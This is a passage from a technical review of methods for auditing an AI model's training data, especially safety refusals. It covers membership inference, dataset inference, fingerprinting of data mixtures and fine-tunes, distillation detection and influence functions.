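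The stage of training also mattered less than the kind of data. Detection was easiest for a stage between pretraining and post-training, but only because that stage contained curated math problems, which were much easier to detect than anything else. So an AUC near 0.9 in a small fine-tuning experiment is a poor guide to what an auditor would get on a released chat model, where 0.6 to 0.7 is more realistic for a single example.

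### Test sets that differ for other reasons

Many early studies reported better results than this, but many of those results were wrong. Researchers often used old Wikipedia articles as members and articles written after the model's training cutoff as non-members. A classifier can separate those two sets by their dates, names and topics. *Excess Separability* reports that Das and colleagues got high AUCs on such sets with "blind" classifiers that never queried the model. A high AUC on those sets is therefore not evidence that a method detects training data.

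Shi and colleagues tried to remove this problem. They took non-members from the same sources as the training data and threw out any candidate in which 20% or more of the 13-token sequences appeared in OLMo 2's training corpus. They then used a search procedure to pick members whose word frequencies, and dates and quality scores where available, matched those of the non-members. As a check, they trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart from word counts alone. Its average AUC was 0.50, which is chance level, as it should be in a fair comparison. When they deliberately mismatched the two sets, the AUCs of the membership tests changed by up to 0.42.

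Auditors can easily make the same mistake with safety data. Suppose an auditor uses refusals from a 2023 dataset as the suspected members and writes new refusals as non-members. If the old ones begin "I apologize, but" and the new ones begin "I can't help with", the test may only measure which opening the model prefers. The word-count classifier takes almost no effort to run and would immediately reveal the difference in wording.

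### Preference pairs

A preference example has three parts: a request $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed a test called PREMIA for the whole triple. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, use this version of it:

$$s = \left[\bar\ell_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \bar\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\right] - \left[\bar\ell_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \bar\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

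Here $\bar\ell$ is the answer's average log-probability per token, and the reference is the model just before preference training. If training raises $\bar\ell$ from −1.2 to −0.9 for the preferred answer to the PIN request and lowers it from −1.0 to −1.4 for the rejected one, the score is 0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.7.

This works well because it measures almost exactly what the training changes. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, adjusts the model to widen this gap on every training pair. Subtracting the rejected answer also largely cancels the effect of shared boilerplate. If both answers open with "I cannot help with that", the probability of those words changes by the same amount in each.

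Yang and colleagues ran the test on data similar to real safety data. They trained Gemma 2 2B-IT with DPO, drawing from 500 helpfulness pairs and 500 harmlessness pairs in Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. Training lasted only 100 steps, so it used some pairs and not others. The used pairs were the members and the rest were the non-members. Because chance decided which pairs were used, the comparison is very fair. The AUC was 0.804 overall and 0.795 on the harmlessness pairs.

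Both figures are rough because they come from only three training runs, each with at most 100 used and 100 unused pairs for the overall figure and at most 55 of each for the harmlessness figure. They were also measured on a model that had no further training after DPO. When the researchers mixed in synthetic pairs about privacy, the AUC on the harmlessness pairs fell to 0.681 with the smallest amount but was back at 0.813 with the largest.

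The main obstacle for an outsider is that PREMIA needs both the rejected answer and the model from just before preference training. Feng and colleagues call access to the base model an optimistic assumption and treat their results as an upper bound on what an attacker could learn. An outsider can feasibly run the test on a public preference dataset and an open model family, but not on a developer's private comparisons, because nobody outside has the triples of prompt, preferred answer and rejected answer.

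### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives an auditor no target answer to score. A common version compares a group of the model's own answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its grade. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. For a math problem, the grader checks only the final number, so the worked solution in the dataset has no effect on training.

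Dai and colleagues tested what this does to membership inference in an October 2026 case study. They mixed 64 problems from the MATH-500 test set into 640 training prompts for Qwen2-7B and held back another 64. After reinforcement learning, the loss on the worked solutions separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.494, which is no better than guessing. Two passes of ordinary fine-tuning had given 0.908. During reinforcement learning, the loss rose by 0.56 on the solutions to the training problems and by almost exactly as much on the solutions to the held-back problems.

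The model's accuracy told the two sets apart a little better. Dai and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each problem before and after training.

| | Accuracy on training problems | Accuracy on held-back problems | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.009 |
| After | 0.170 | 0.088 | 0.082 |

The 95% confidence interval for the final gap runs from 0.008 to 0.159, barely excluding zero. More than half of the gap's widening came from the model getting worse at the held-back problems. This is decent evidence that behavior can reveal training when the loss does not, but an auditor could not use the gap to identify a particular problem used in training.

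*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such changes to test whether a single prompt was in the training data. Its method, DIBA, samples several answers from the trained model and from the model before reinforcement learning, and records how often each model succeeds and how far the trained model's token probabilities have drifted from the earlier model's. A classifier combines these measurements. DIBA's AUC ranged from 0.713 to 0.835 across two model sizes and two training algorithms, compared with 0.562 to 0.582 for a test using loss alone. In the main experiments, the classifier learned from labeled examples from the same source, which a real auditor would seldom have.

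The results depended heavily on how much the model had left to learn:

| Prompts | AUC of DIBA |
|---|---|
| Both models always succeed | 0.485 to 0.551 |
| Both models always fail | 0.528 to 0.687 |
| All others | 0.765 to 0.937 |

The formula for the advantage explains the first row. If every answer to a prompt gets the same grade, every advantage is zero, and the prompt hardly changes the model. In safety training, a model that already refused the PIN request every time should therefore learn almost nothing from seeing it again, and DIBA would have nothing to detect. Borderline requests, which the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, should leave clearer traces. Liu and colleagues tested math, instruction-following and tool use, but not refusals, so the claims about safety training are inferences from the formula.

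Their main training run also lasted 60 passes over the data, while the checkpoints Dai and colleagues studied correspond to one or two. DIBA did little better than chance early in training, so the repeated passes may explain much of its success.

Another test needs only sampled text. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, noticed that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, especially when the prompt was in the training set. They sample 32 answers and find the edit distance from each answer to its nearest neighbor, which is 1 minus the normalized Levenshtein similarity from the extraction section. The score is the average of the $k$ smallest of these distances:

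$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} \text{NN}_{(t)}(x)$$

The test sets $k$ to 10, and a low score suggests that the prompt was used in training. The average AUC over eight models was 0.70. It was 0.75 for Open-Reasoner-Zero, the model that reproduced some of its training questions word for word in the extraction experiments.

For the four publicly released models, the training prompts and the comparison prompts came from different problem collections. Many of the comparison problems were from recent competitions, and models may give more varied answers to harder problems whether or not they trained on them. The AUC averaged 0.68 for the other four models, which had a more controlled setup, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

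When Zhang and colleagues reworded the training prompts of one model, the method's AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. This helps in detecting a leaked test set, but it limits the study of lexical fingerprints because the method can't identify which version of a prompt the developer used. The method may also work badly on refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat opens nearly all of its refusals with the same stock phrases, so they may look equally uniform whether or not the request was in the training data.

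An auditor with access to the model's weights can also use reinforcement learning to test whether the model was trained on a given text. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the first part of each candidate text and rewards it for continuations that resemble the real ending or one of several decoys. After some of this training, the model should reconstruct the texts it had originally trained on more easily than the other candidates. The method is meant to detect data from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and training on another model's outputs. Yin and colleagues did not test it on data from reinforcement learning.

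Their results on fine-tuning data, for the stronger of two variants, look like this:

| Fine-tuning data | How members differ from non-members | Plain loss | Reference loss | Active reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad math | Random split | 0.537 | 0.703 | 0.705 |
| AIME competition math | Older against newer problems | 0.711 | 0.678 | 0.859 |
| Tulu 3, Aya subset | Included in or left out of the public mix | 0.620 | 0.680 | 0.665 |
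| Tulu 3, WildChat subset | Included in or left out of the public mix | 0.518 | 0.662 | 0.656 |

Active reconstruction has a large advantage only on the AIME problems, where members and non-members come from different years. The older problems may also have been in the pretraining data. On the random split, active reconstruction ties with reference loss, which takes much less compute, and on the real training mix of Tulu 3, an open chat model, it does slightly worse. It is still useful when no reference model is available, because it beats plain loss in every row.

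### Pooling evidence across a dataset

Dataset inference tests whether a developer used a whole dataset by combining weak evidence from many of its examples. A per-example AUC of 0.55 is too close to chance to show whether one refusal was used for training, but combining the scores of a thousand refusals can be enough to show whether the set was used.

Wu and Cao describe a version that Maini and colleagues developed for language models. The auditor needs the suspected dataset and a comparison set that the developer certainly did not use, and splits each in half. The auditor trains a small model on the first halves to combine several membership scores into one, then applies it to the second halves and tests whether the suspected examples score higher on average. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) describes this test as a Welch's t-test, a standard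 comparison of two averages, with a 1% significance level.

To see how pooling helps, assume that the scores of used and unused examples follow bell curves of equal width. The standardized difference $d$, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, then follows from the AUC:

$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.55 gives $d$ of about 0.18, so the two curves overlap almost completely. With $n$ independent examples on each side, the test statistic is about

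$$z = d\sqrt{n/2}$$

With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, $z$ is about 4.0. Chance alone would produce a value that high about three times in 100,000. Significance at the 1% level requires a $z$ of only 2.33, which about 340 examples in each group would give on average.

The examples have to be independent, though, and safety datasets contain many near-duplicates. Suppose the 1,000 examples on each side consist of 100 distinct examples, each appearing in ten slightly altered versions that score about the same. The extra versions add no information, so $n$ is 100 and $z$ falls to about 1.3. Chance alone would produce a $z$ that high about one time in ten, so the result is weak evidence.

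An auditor who overlooked the near-duplicates and set $n$ to 1,000 in the formula would understate the random variation by a factor of about three. A test that should wrongly accuse 1% of innocent developers would then accuse about 23% of them, which is worse than losing power. The simplest fix is to group the near-duplicates and count each group once.

Pooling also makes any error from an unfair comparison look more certain. Suppose the suspected dataset differs slightly in style from the comparison set, and this alone gives an AUC of 0.52. With 10,000 independent examples on each side, $z$ would be about 5.0 even if the developer had used none of the suspected examples. Wu and Cao warn that a mismatch between the sets can produce false positives, as does the paper on audio models.

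A dataset's owner can avoid this by splitting the data at random before release and keeping one part private, or by planting marker strings in it. Someone who audits a public safety dataset years later has no private part to compare against. Examples from another safety dataset are a poor substitute because they would differ in style, and the developer may have trained on some of them too, since these datasets borrow from one another.

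### Which parts of a safety example count as evidence

Many models assign a high probability to a stock refusal whether or not they were trained on it, so it adds little to a membership test. Suppose examples with the refusal "I cannot help with that" pass the auditor's threshold 90% of the time if they were used in training and 85% of the time if they weren't. A pass then raises the odds that the developer used the example by a factor of only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. If examples whose rationale includes an odd detail, such as the neighbor's savings, pass 30% of the time when used and 3% when unused, a pass multiplies the odds by 10.

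These percentages are invented, and the argument is reasoning rather than a finding about safety data. Its best support comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that words common throughout a fine-tuning set became easier to predict in texts whether or not they were used in the fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues tested harmlessness pairs, but they scored each answer as a whole, without separating stock phrases from unusual ones.

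The request should be more distinctive than the refusal, since thousands of harmful requests can share one answer. However, the extraction experiments showed that masking weakens the trace a request leaves, and Lu and colleagues describe masking as common practice. An auditor who scores only the request may therefore find little evidence of the example, even if the developer used it.

Scoring the answer conditioned on the request may work better. The auditor could measure the loss on the PIN rationale after its own request, and again after a similar request about a coworker's password. A model that had trained on the pair should have an unusually low loss on the rationale after the original request. Repeating the calculation with a model that had not seen the data would show how much of the difference comes from the rationale fitting its own request better. Stock wording would hardly affect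 the result, because it is about equally likely after either request.

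## Inferring the kind of training data from a model's outputs

Membership tests start from examples that a developer may have used. An auditor without such examples can still ask a broader question, such as whether people or another model wrote the refusals in the training data. The usual method is to train a classifier on text from known sources and then apply it to the audited model's outputs. This works well only when the sources are large and distinct, and it can mislead when one model has been trained on another's answers.

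### From datasets to models

*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) studies seven public pretraining datasets, all filtered from CommonCrawl, an archive of web pages. The datasets look much alike to human readers. Two machine learning researchers tried to tell whether passages came from C4 or FineWeb, two of the datasets, and were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

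The classifier was a language model with 160 million parameters. Mansour and Heckel replaced its final layer so that it would predict which dataset a text came from instead of the next token. After training on 160 million tokens from each dataset, it identified the correct dataset about 87% of the time on the same pair.

They then tested whether these differences survive in a model's output. They trained a classifier to distinguish text from RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, and it identified 89.76% of unseen passages correctly. They then prompted three base models, each pretrained on only one of these datasets, with a single token and collected 8,192 passages from each model. The classifier matched 89.15% of the generated passages to the right dataset, almost the same as for the original text.

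This is strong evidence because the classifier had learned only from the original web text, so it couldn't have picked up patterns specific to the three models. Such patterns do exist. When Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier on generated passages, it told the three models apart 95.59% of the time, better than the result for the datasets themselves. An auditor who trains a classifier on model outputs may therefore be identifying the model more than its data.

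Later training weakens the trace of pretraining but doesn't erase it. In a two-way classification between RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, accuracy was 99.0% on the original text, 97.4% on text from base models trained on them, and 89.1% on text from the instruction-tuned versions of those models. This is a source of error in audits of safety data, because some patterns in a chat model's writing come from pretraining.

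### Vocabulary, format and content

To find out what the classifier was using, Mansour and Heckel used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the passages from C4 and FineWeb, then trained new classifiers on the rewritten text.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, keeping the layout | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Rewritten with line breaks and lists discouraged | 66.0% |
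| Original words, with line breaks and list markers removed | 72.4% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Changing the words but keeping the layout lowered the score by only four points, while removing the layout but keeping the words lowered it by 15, so layout mattered more than exact wording for this pair. The strongest rewrite changed both wording and layout. It also shortened the FineWeb passages more than the C4 ones, which weakened another clue.

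The 63.5% result shows that the two vocabularies differ, but it doesn't measure how much vocabulary contributes, because it comes from a much simpler method than the other results and because word counts also reflect content. For example, a page that often uses the word "flour" is probably about baking.

Content probably helps less in telling C4 from FineWeb than it does for most pairs of datasets. When GPT-4o-mini sorted samples into 13 themes, these two had similar mixes, while FineWeb-Edu had far more science and education. Format can matter more for other datasets than it does for this pair. The software behind DCLM-Baseline often puts blank lines between sentences, and the classifier could tell that dataset from any of the others at least 97% of the time.

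An auditor could run the same tests on refusals. If a classifier can tell two safety datasets apart only when the text keeps its bullet points and paragraph breaks, the difference is in the templates. If it still succeeds without that formatting but fails on paraphrases, the difference is in the wording.

### Estimating the mixture

A model pretrained on several sources should produce text from each source in roughly the training proportions when prompted with a random token. Mansour and Heckel tested this on two models with known training mixtures, one with four sources and one with seven. They generated 2,048 passages from each model and counted how many the classifier assigned to each source.

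The counts were close to the true proportions for most sources, but not for C4 and general CommonCrawl text, which are hard to separate because C4 is a filtered part of CommonCrawl. The classifier assigned some passages to C4 even when the model hadn't trained on it. Mansour and Heckel point out that the same problem arises whenever two datasets combine the same sources in different proportions. Safety datasets often borrow from one another, so they are likely to have this problem.

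Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, try to correct for the classifier's mistakes. They first run the classifier on text whose source they know and record the average probability $C_{ij}$ that it gives to source $j$ when the text comes from source $i$. If $\pi$ is the list of true shares and $\bar p$ is the classifier's average output on the generated text, then $\bar p \approx C^\top \pi$. The estimate is the set of shares that fits best:

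$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\,\lVert C^\top\pi-\bar p\rVert^2$$

where the shares can't be negative and must add up to 1.

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of human-written refusals and 20% of model-written ones as human-written. If it labels 41% of a model's refusals as human-written, the corrected estimate of the human-written share is 30%, since 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41. If the classifier could barely tell human-written refusals from model-written ones, and the two rates were 55% and 50%, an error of one percentage point in the percentage labeled human-written would change the corrected estimate by 20 points.

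Luo and colleagues' method for estimating a model's training mixture works much better when the sources are distinct than when they are similar. They score an estimate by its overlap with the true mixture, where 100% is perfect. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 and six broad sources, the overlap was 95.1%, although averaging the classifier's outputs gave 93.4%. When they treated C4 and CommonCrawl as separate sources, the overlap fell to 42.4%. For a coding model and 87 programming languages, it was 30.4%.

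A high overlap can also hide large errors in small sources. The overlap for OLMo-1B was 94.5%:

| Source | True share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 81.1% | 84.0% |
| GitHub | 13.4% | 12.9% |
| Stack Exchange | 2.9% | 0.08% |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 2.3% | 0.09% |
| Books | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The estimate for Stack Exchange is too low by a factor of about 36, and the one for Wikipedia is too high by a factor of about 20. Safety examples are probably a small part of most models' training data, so their estimated share could be just as far off.

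In the experiment most relevant to safety, Luo and colleagues used small GPT-2 models in which toxic text made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the training tokens. They estimated these shares at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. The estimates rise with the true share, which could help an auditor decide which models to examine first. But all three are two to three percentage points too high, and the researchers report no estimate for a model trained without toxic text, so a model with a small positive estimate may have had no toxic text in its training data.

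Both papers estimated pretraining mixtures, and Luo and colleagues warn that later alignment training may distort the estimates. A chat model given one random token tends to reply with something like an offer of help. Prompting it with an empty chat template avoids this, but the extraction experiments suggested that such samples can miss specialized data. Prompt choice matters even for a base model. When Luo and colleagues replaced neutral prompts with expository ones, the overlap for OLMo-1B fell from 94.5% to 22.7%.

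The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to infer the mixture of training data from a model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. This method reveals only the data used to build the tokenizer. Developers normally build the tokenizer before pretraining, so the method is unlikely to reveal anything about safety data they added later.

### Recognizing the subject of a fine-tune

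In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune one small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, twice on each of 18 public datasets. The datasets covered five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and narrative prose. He then gave each of the 36 fine-tunes 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine."

Rane trained a classifier to name the domain of each fine-tune from its answers, its activations or statistics about its changed weights. To test the classifier on one dataset, Rane removed both fine-tunes made from that dataset and trained it on the rest, so it had to recognize a medical fine-tune, for example, from those made with other medical datasets.

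This design matters because recognizing a particular dataset is much easier than inferring its domain. In a pilot, Rane held out only one of the two fine-tunes for each dataset, and the classifier scored 100%. A check with shuffled labels showed that it was matching each held-out fine-tune to the other one trained on the same dataset and had learned nothing general about domains.

| Evidence | Accuracy (chance is 20%) | 95% confidence interval |
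|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 64% | 42% to 86% |
| Activations | 61% | 42% to 81% |
| Weights | 42% | 19% to 64% |

The intervals are wide because two fine-tunes from the same dataset are not independent, which leaves only 18 datasets. The results for outputs and activations are clearly better than chance, but the result for weights may not be. The order of the first two rows means little, since outputs gave 23 correct answers out of 36 and activations gave 22. Anyone with the weights can generate the outputs, so the weights can't contain less information than the outputs do. The low score for weights probably reflects Rane's choice of statistics, which recorded the size of the weight changes but not their direction.

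Accuracy stayed at 64% when Rane used only the generated text, without token probabilities, which is encouraging for an outside auditor. However, a single average embedding of each fine-tune's answers reached 61% by itself. Most of the evidence therefore came from what the answers were about, and much less of it can have come from distinctive wording.

None of the five domains was safety. A classifier could probably tell a safety fine-tune from a medical one, because the safety fine-tune would refuse more. Knowing what kind of safety data the developer used would be more useful, but the subject matter would hardly help identify it. Testing whether a classifier can identify the kind would take several datasets of each, such as refusals written by people, built from templates or generated by another model, all covering the same harmful topics.

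The experimenter would have to hold out whole groups of datasets that share entries, or the classifier could recognize borrowed examples. The model-written refusals should come from several models, so that the classifier doesn't just learn one model's style. The prompts should include harmful requests, since a question about someone's morning routine may never produce a refusal. The safety examples should be mixed into a larger fine-tuning set, as they often are in practice. Rane trained each model on a single dataset, which probably made the domains easier to recognize.

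### Narrow fine-tuning in a model's activations

Research on activations shows how much this mixing matters. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms (models trained to have a known property). Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others to give bad medical or financial advice.

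The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they calculated the average difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right)$$

To interpret this difference, they inserted it into the model's processing of a nearly empty prompt and checked which tokens the model then predicted. They also added a multiple of it to the activations while the model answered ordinary requests. When they did this to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling risk and buying high-growth stocks.

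An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained for. With these clues and five questions to the models, it identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the model organisms, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions but no clues. It got most of the specific details right for 30% with the clues and 1% without them.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are so readable because all the training documents share some meaning. If every document is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time, even when processing other text. They tested this by replacing the part of the activation that lay along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's value. This made all three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the constant signal was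 a form of overfitting. In the third model, replacing activations along unrelated directions was also disruptive, so its result is hard to interpret.

Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. One unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade fell below the level for identifying the general topic. In some cases the models also learned the false facts less well. Comparisons between ordinary chat models and their base versions showed little or no readable trace, although the researchers had to use a public chat dataset in place of the real training data.

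If this explanation is right, a final stage of training on only refusals might leave a readable trace, while the same refusals scattered through a broad chat dataset probably would not. The method also requires the activations of both the fine-tuned model and the original, not just their outputs, so it cannot be used on closed models or on open ones whose developers never released an earlier version.

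### Distinctive styles

The outputs of chat models are easy to tell apart, even without knowing their training data. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) did this in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* by counting short sequences of words, characters and parts of speech. They also found that tuning a model for chat changed its mix of parts of speech without changing its architecture, and they suggest that training data may cause such fingerprints directly.

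In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) compared eight newer models from different families. Their classifier identified the right model for 81% of responses, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When they had another model paraphrase every response and removed the formatting, capital letters and punctuation, accuracy fell to 56%. Accuracy fell from 52% to 23% using only features such as length, headings and punctuation, and from 80% to 54% using only word and character patterns. Wording therefore seems to identify these chat models better than layout does, unlike in the C4 and FineWeb experiment.

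Short or tightly constrained answers provide less evidence about the kind of training data. With 50 words of the paraphrased and stripped text, accuracy was between 22% and 27%. On the original responses, accuracy was 95% for arguments and advice but 36% for rewriting tasks. Refusals are often short, so an auditor would usually need many of them.

A model's habits sometimes seem to reflect its training data. According to *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), Qwen models given almost no prompt write many multiple-choice exam questions, which may mean they trained on many exams and textbooks. But a model can have a distinctive style even if its training data isn't unusual. Modarres and colleagues cite earlier researchers who could distinguish models whose training differed only in details such as the random starting weights or the order of the data.

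### Shared teachers

Two models can also write alike without having trained on the same dataset. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. The student picks up some of the teacher's style, and an auditor may mistake the similarity for evidence of a shared dataset.

Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data may have included GPT-4o's answers to prompts from OpenHermes-2.5, a public instruction dataset. They gave prompts from that dataset to seven popular chat models and trained classifiers to tell each pair of models apart by their answers. The classifiers did fairly well on every pair except GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, where the error rate was 48.7%, about the same as guessing. A much stronger classifier lowered it to 30%, which was still far higher than for the other pairs. The two models were easier to tell apart on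 prompts from two other instruction datasets, Alpaca and UltraChat.

They then checked that distillation can have this effect. The stronger classifier distinguished Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from GPT-4o with 97.4% accuracy. After they fine-tuned Qwen on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 OpenHermes prompts, accuracy on new prompts from the same dataset fell to 79.8%.

This shows that distillation makes models more alike, but it doesn't prove that distillation is why DeepSeek-V3 resembles GPT-4o. Both models could have learned from the same public answers, or from a third model. A clear difference in style doesn't rule out distillation either, since Modarres and colleagues could tell three distilled students from their teachers with accuracies of 75%, 78% and nearly 100%.

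The same ambiguity affects refusals. Suppose two models answer the PIN request by calling it fraud and warning that the neighbor could lose her savings. Their developers may have used the same safety dataset, or they may have used the same teacher model to write refusals to entirely different requests. Training with similar rewards could also have led both models to use some of the same words.

The teacher is much easier to identify when an earlier version of the student is available. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) had each candidate teacher answer a set of prompts, then measured how much more likely each teacher's answers were under the student than under the earlier version. This is the reference-model score from membership inference, applied to a teacher's answers instead of a suspected training example.

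The researchers tested the method on 19 students they had distilled themselves, each with four candidate teachers, and it found the right teacher every time. Without the earlier version, the zlib score was right for every student of Llama-3.3-70B and wrong for every student of the other two teachers, the same result as always choosing Llama. Comparing the texts by their embeddings did little better, finding the right teacher for 100% of Llama's students, 17% of Qwen's and 0% of GPT-OSS's.

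The near-perfect result applies to students with one teacher and no further training, and it requires token probabilities. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) presents SCOUT, which is designed for students that have had further training and uses only text from the student and the candidate teachers. The paper also points out that one earlier method based on sentence patterns always picks a candidate because it has no built-in way to reject them all.

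An auditor who has identified a model's teacher may also want to know whether the developer used a particular safety dataset. One test would be to measure how similar two models' refusals are on requests from that dataset, and then on new requests about the same topics. A shared teacher should make the refusals similar on both sets, while a shared dataset should make them especially similar on its own requests. The OpenHermes result fits the shared-dataset pattern, but it is only suggestive because Alpaca and UltraChat contain different kinds of prompts. Both explanations can also be true at once, since a developer may have asked a teacher to answer the requests in a public dataset.

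## Tracing a behavior to training examples and rewards

Two models that share an odd phrase may share a dataset, a teacher or only a similar reward. Researchers often can't tell which from the outputs, but they sometimes can from the developer's records. Data attribution estimates which training examples caused a behavior. It requires the training data, the model's weights and, for the most convincing tests, enough computing power to retrain the model. Only developers, auditors they give access to and researchers working on models with public data can use it, but they can confirm or refute explanations inferred from the model's behavior.

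Suppose a model refuses to help a user write a letter to a landlord, and an auditor blames the PIN example. The auditor could test this directly by deleting that example, retraining the model and checking whether it still refuses. Testing every example in a set of 64,000 this way would take 64,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the results of those runs using one trained model.

### The influence function

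Fine-tuning minimizes the average loss over $N$ examples:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}L(z_j,\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $L(z_j,\theta)$ is the loss on example $z_j$. Now give one example, $z_i$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$. Training then minimizes $J(\theta)+\epsilon L(z_i,\theta)$ and ends at slightly different weights, $\theta_\epsilon$.

A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

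$$\nabla J(\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon=0$, shows how the weights move:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z_i,\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss, which measures its curvature. In a direction where the loss curves sharply, even a small move makes the model worse on the other examples, so the extra weight on $z_i$ doesn't move the model far. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ accounts for this.

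The auditor also needs a number $f$ that measures the behavior, such as the log-probability of "I cannot help with that" after the landlord request. Multiplying the movement of the weights by the gradient of $f$ gives the influence of the example on the behavior:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_i)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$$

A positive score predicts that giving the example more weight would strengthen the behavior. Deleting the example corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/N$, so the predicted change is minus the score divided by $N$.

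A model with a billion weights has a curvature matrix with $10^{18}$ entries, far too many to compute or invert. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a common approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and assumes that the statistics of the layer's inputs and of the gradients at its outputs can be multiplied together. For a layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, EK-FAC replaces a matrix of 16 trillion entries with two matrices of 4 million entries each, plus a correction for each direction.

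The derivation also assumes that training reached a true minimum. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely train a language model that far, and the usual mathematical fixes change what the score estimates. Scores for single examples can also miss the effects of groups. In safety data, deleting one of a thousand near-identical refusals may change almost nothing, even if deleting all of them would change a lot.

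### How boilerplate can dominate a score

Some methods leave out the curvature to save computing power. A hypothetical model with only two weights illustrates the effect. The first weight controls the stock opening "I cannot help with that", and the second controls warnings about what a victim could lose. The curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The behavior is a refusal that contains both parts, and its gradient is (2, 1).

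| | Stock refusal | Refusal with an unusual warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the example's loss | (−4, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Score without curvature | 8 | 2 |
| Score with curvature | 2 | 2 |

Without the curvature, the stock refusal scores −(2 × −4 + 1 × 0) = 8 and the other example scores −(2 × 0 + 1 × −2) = 2. Including the curvature means dividing each component of the loss gradient by the curvature in that direction. The gradients become (−1, 0) and (0, −2), and both examples score 2. The stock refusal looked four times as influential only because it had a large gradient in a direction where the rest of the data tightly constrains the model.

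Shared wording can plausibly have high curvature. EK-FAC estimates the curvature in a direction from the average squared gradient of the training examples along it, so if thousands of refusals contribute to the gradient in one direction, EK-FAC gives it a high curvature estimate and heavily down-weights it. The effect should be strongest while the model is still learning a stock opening, or when the data contains competing openings such as "I cannot" and "I can't". Once the model predicts an opening almost perfectly, the loss on those words has almost no gradient.

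Another common adjustment divides each score by the size of the training example's gradient. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, does this to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating. But Sindlinger and colleagues found that among the ten most influential sentences for factual questions, 22% had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the adjustment, which gives each mention more weight in a very short text. A five-word refusal could rank higher for the same reason, so an auditor should check whether a ranking holds without the adjustment.

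### Causes or shared words

Training examples that an attribution method ranks as influential often share words with the output they supposedly explain. Those words could have caused the behavior, or the method could just be matching words, as a search engine does.

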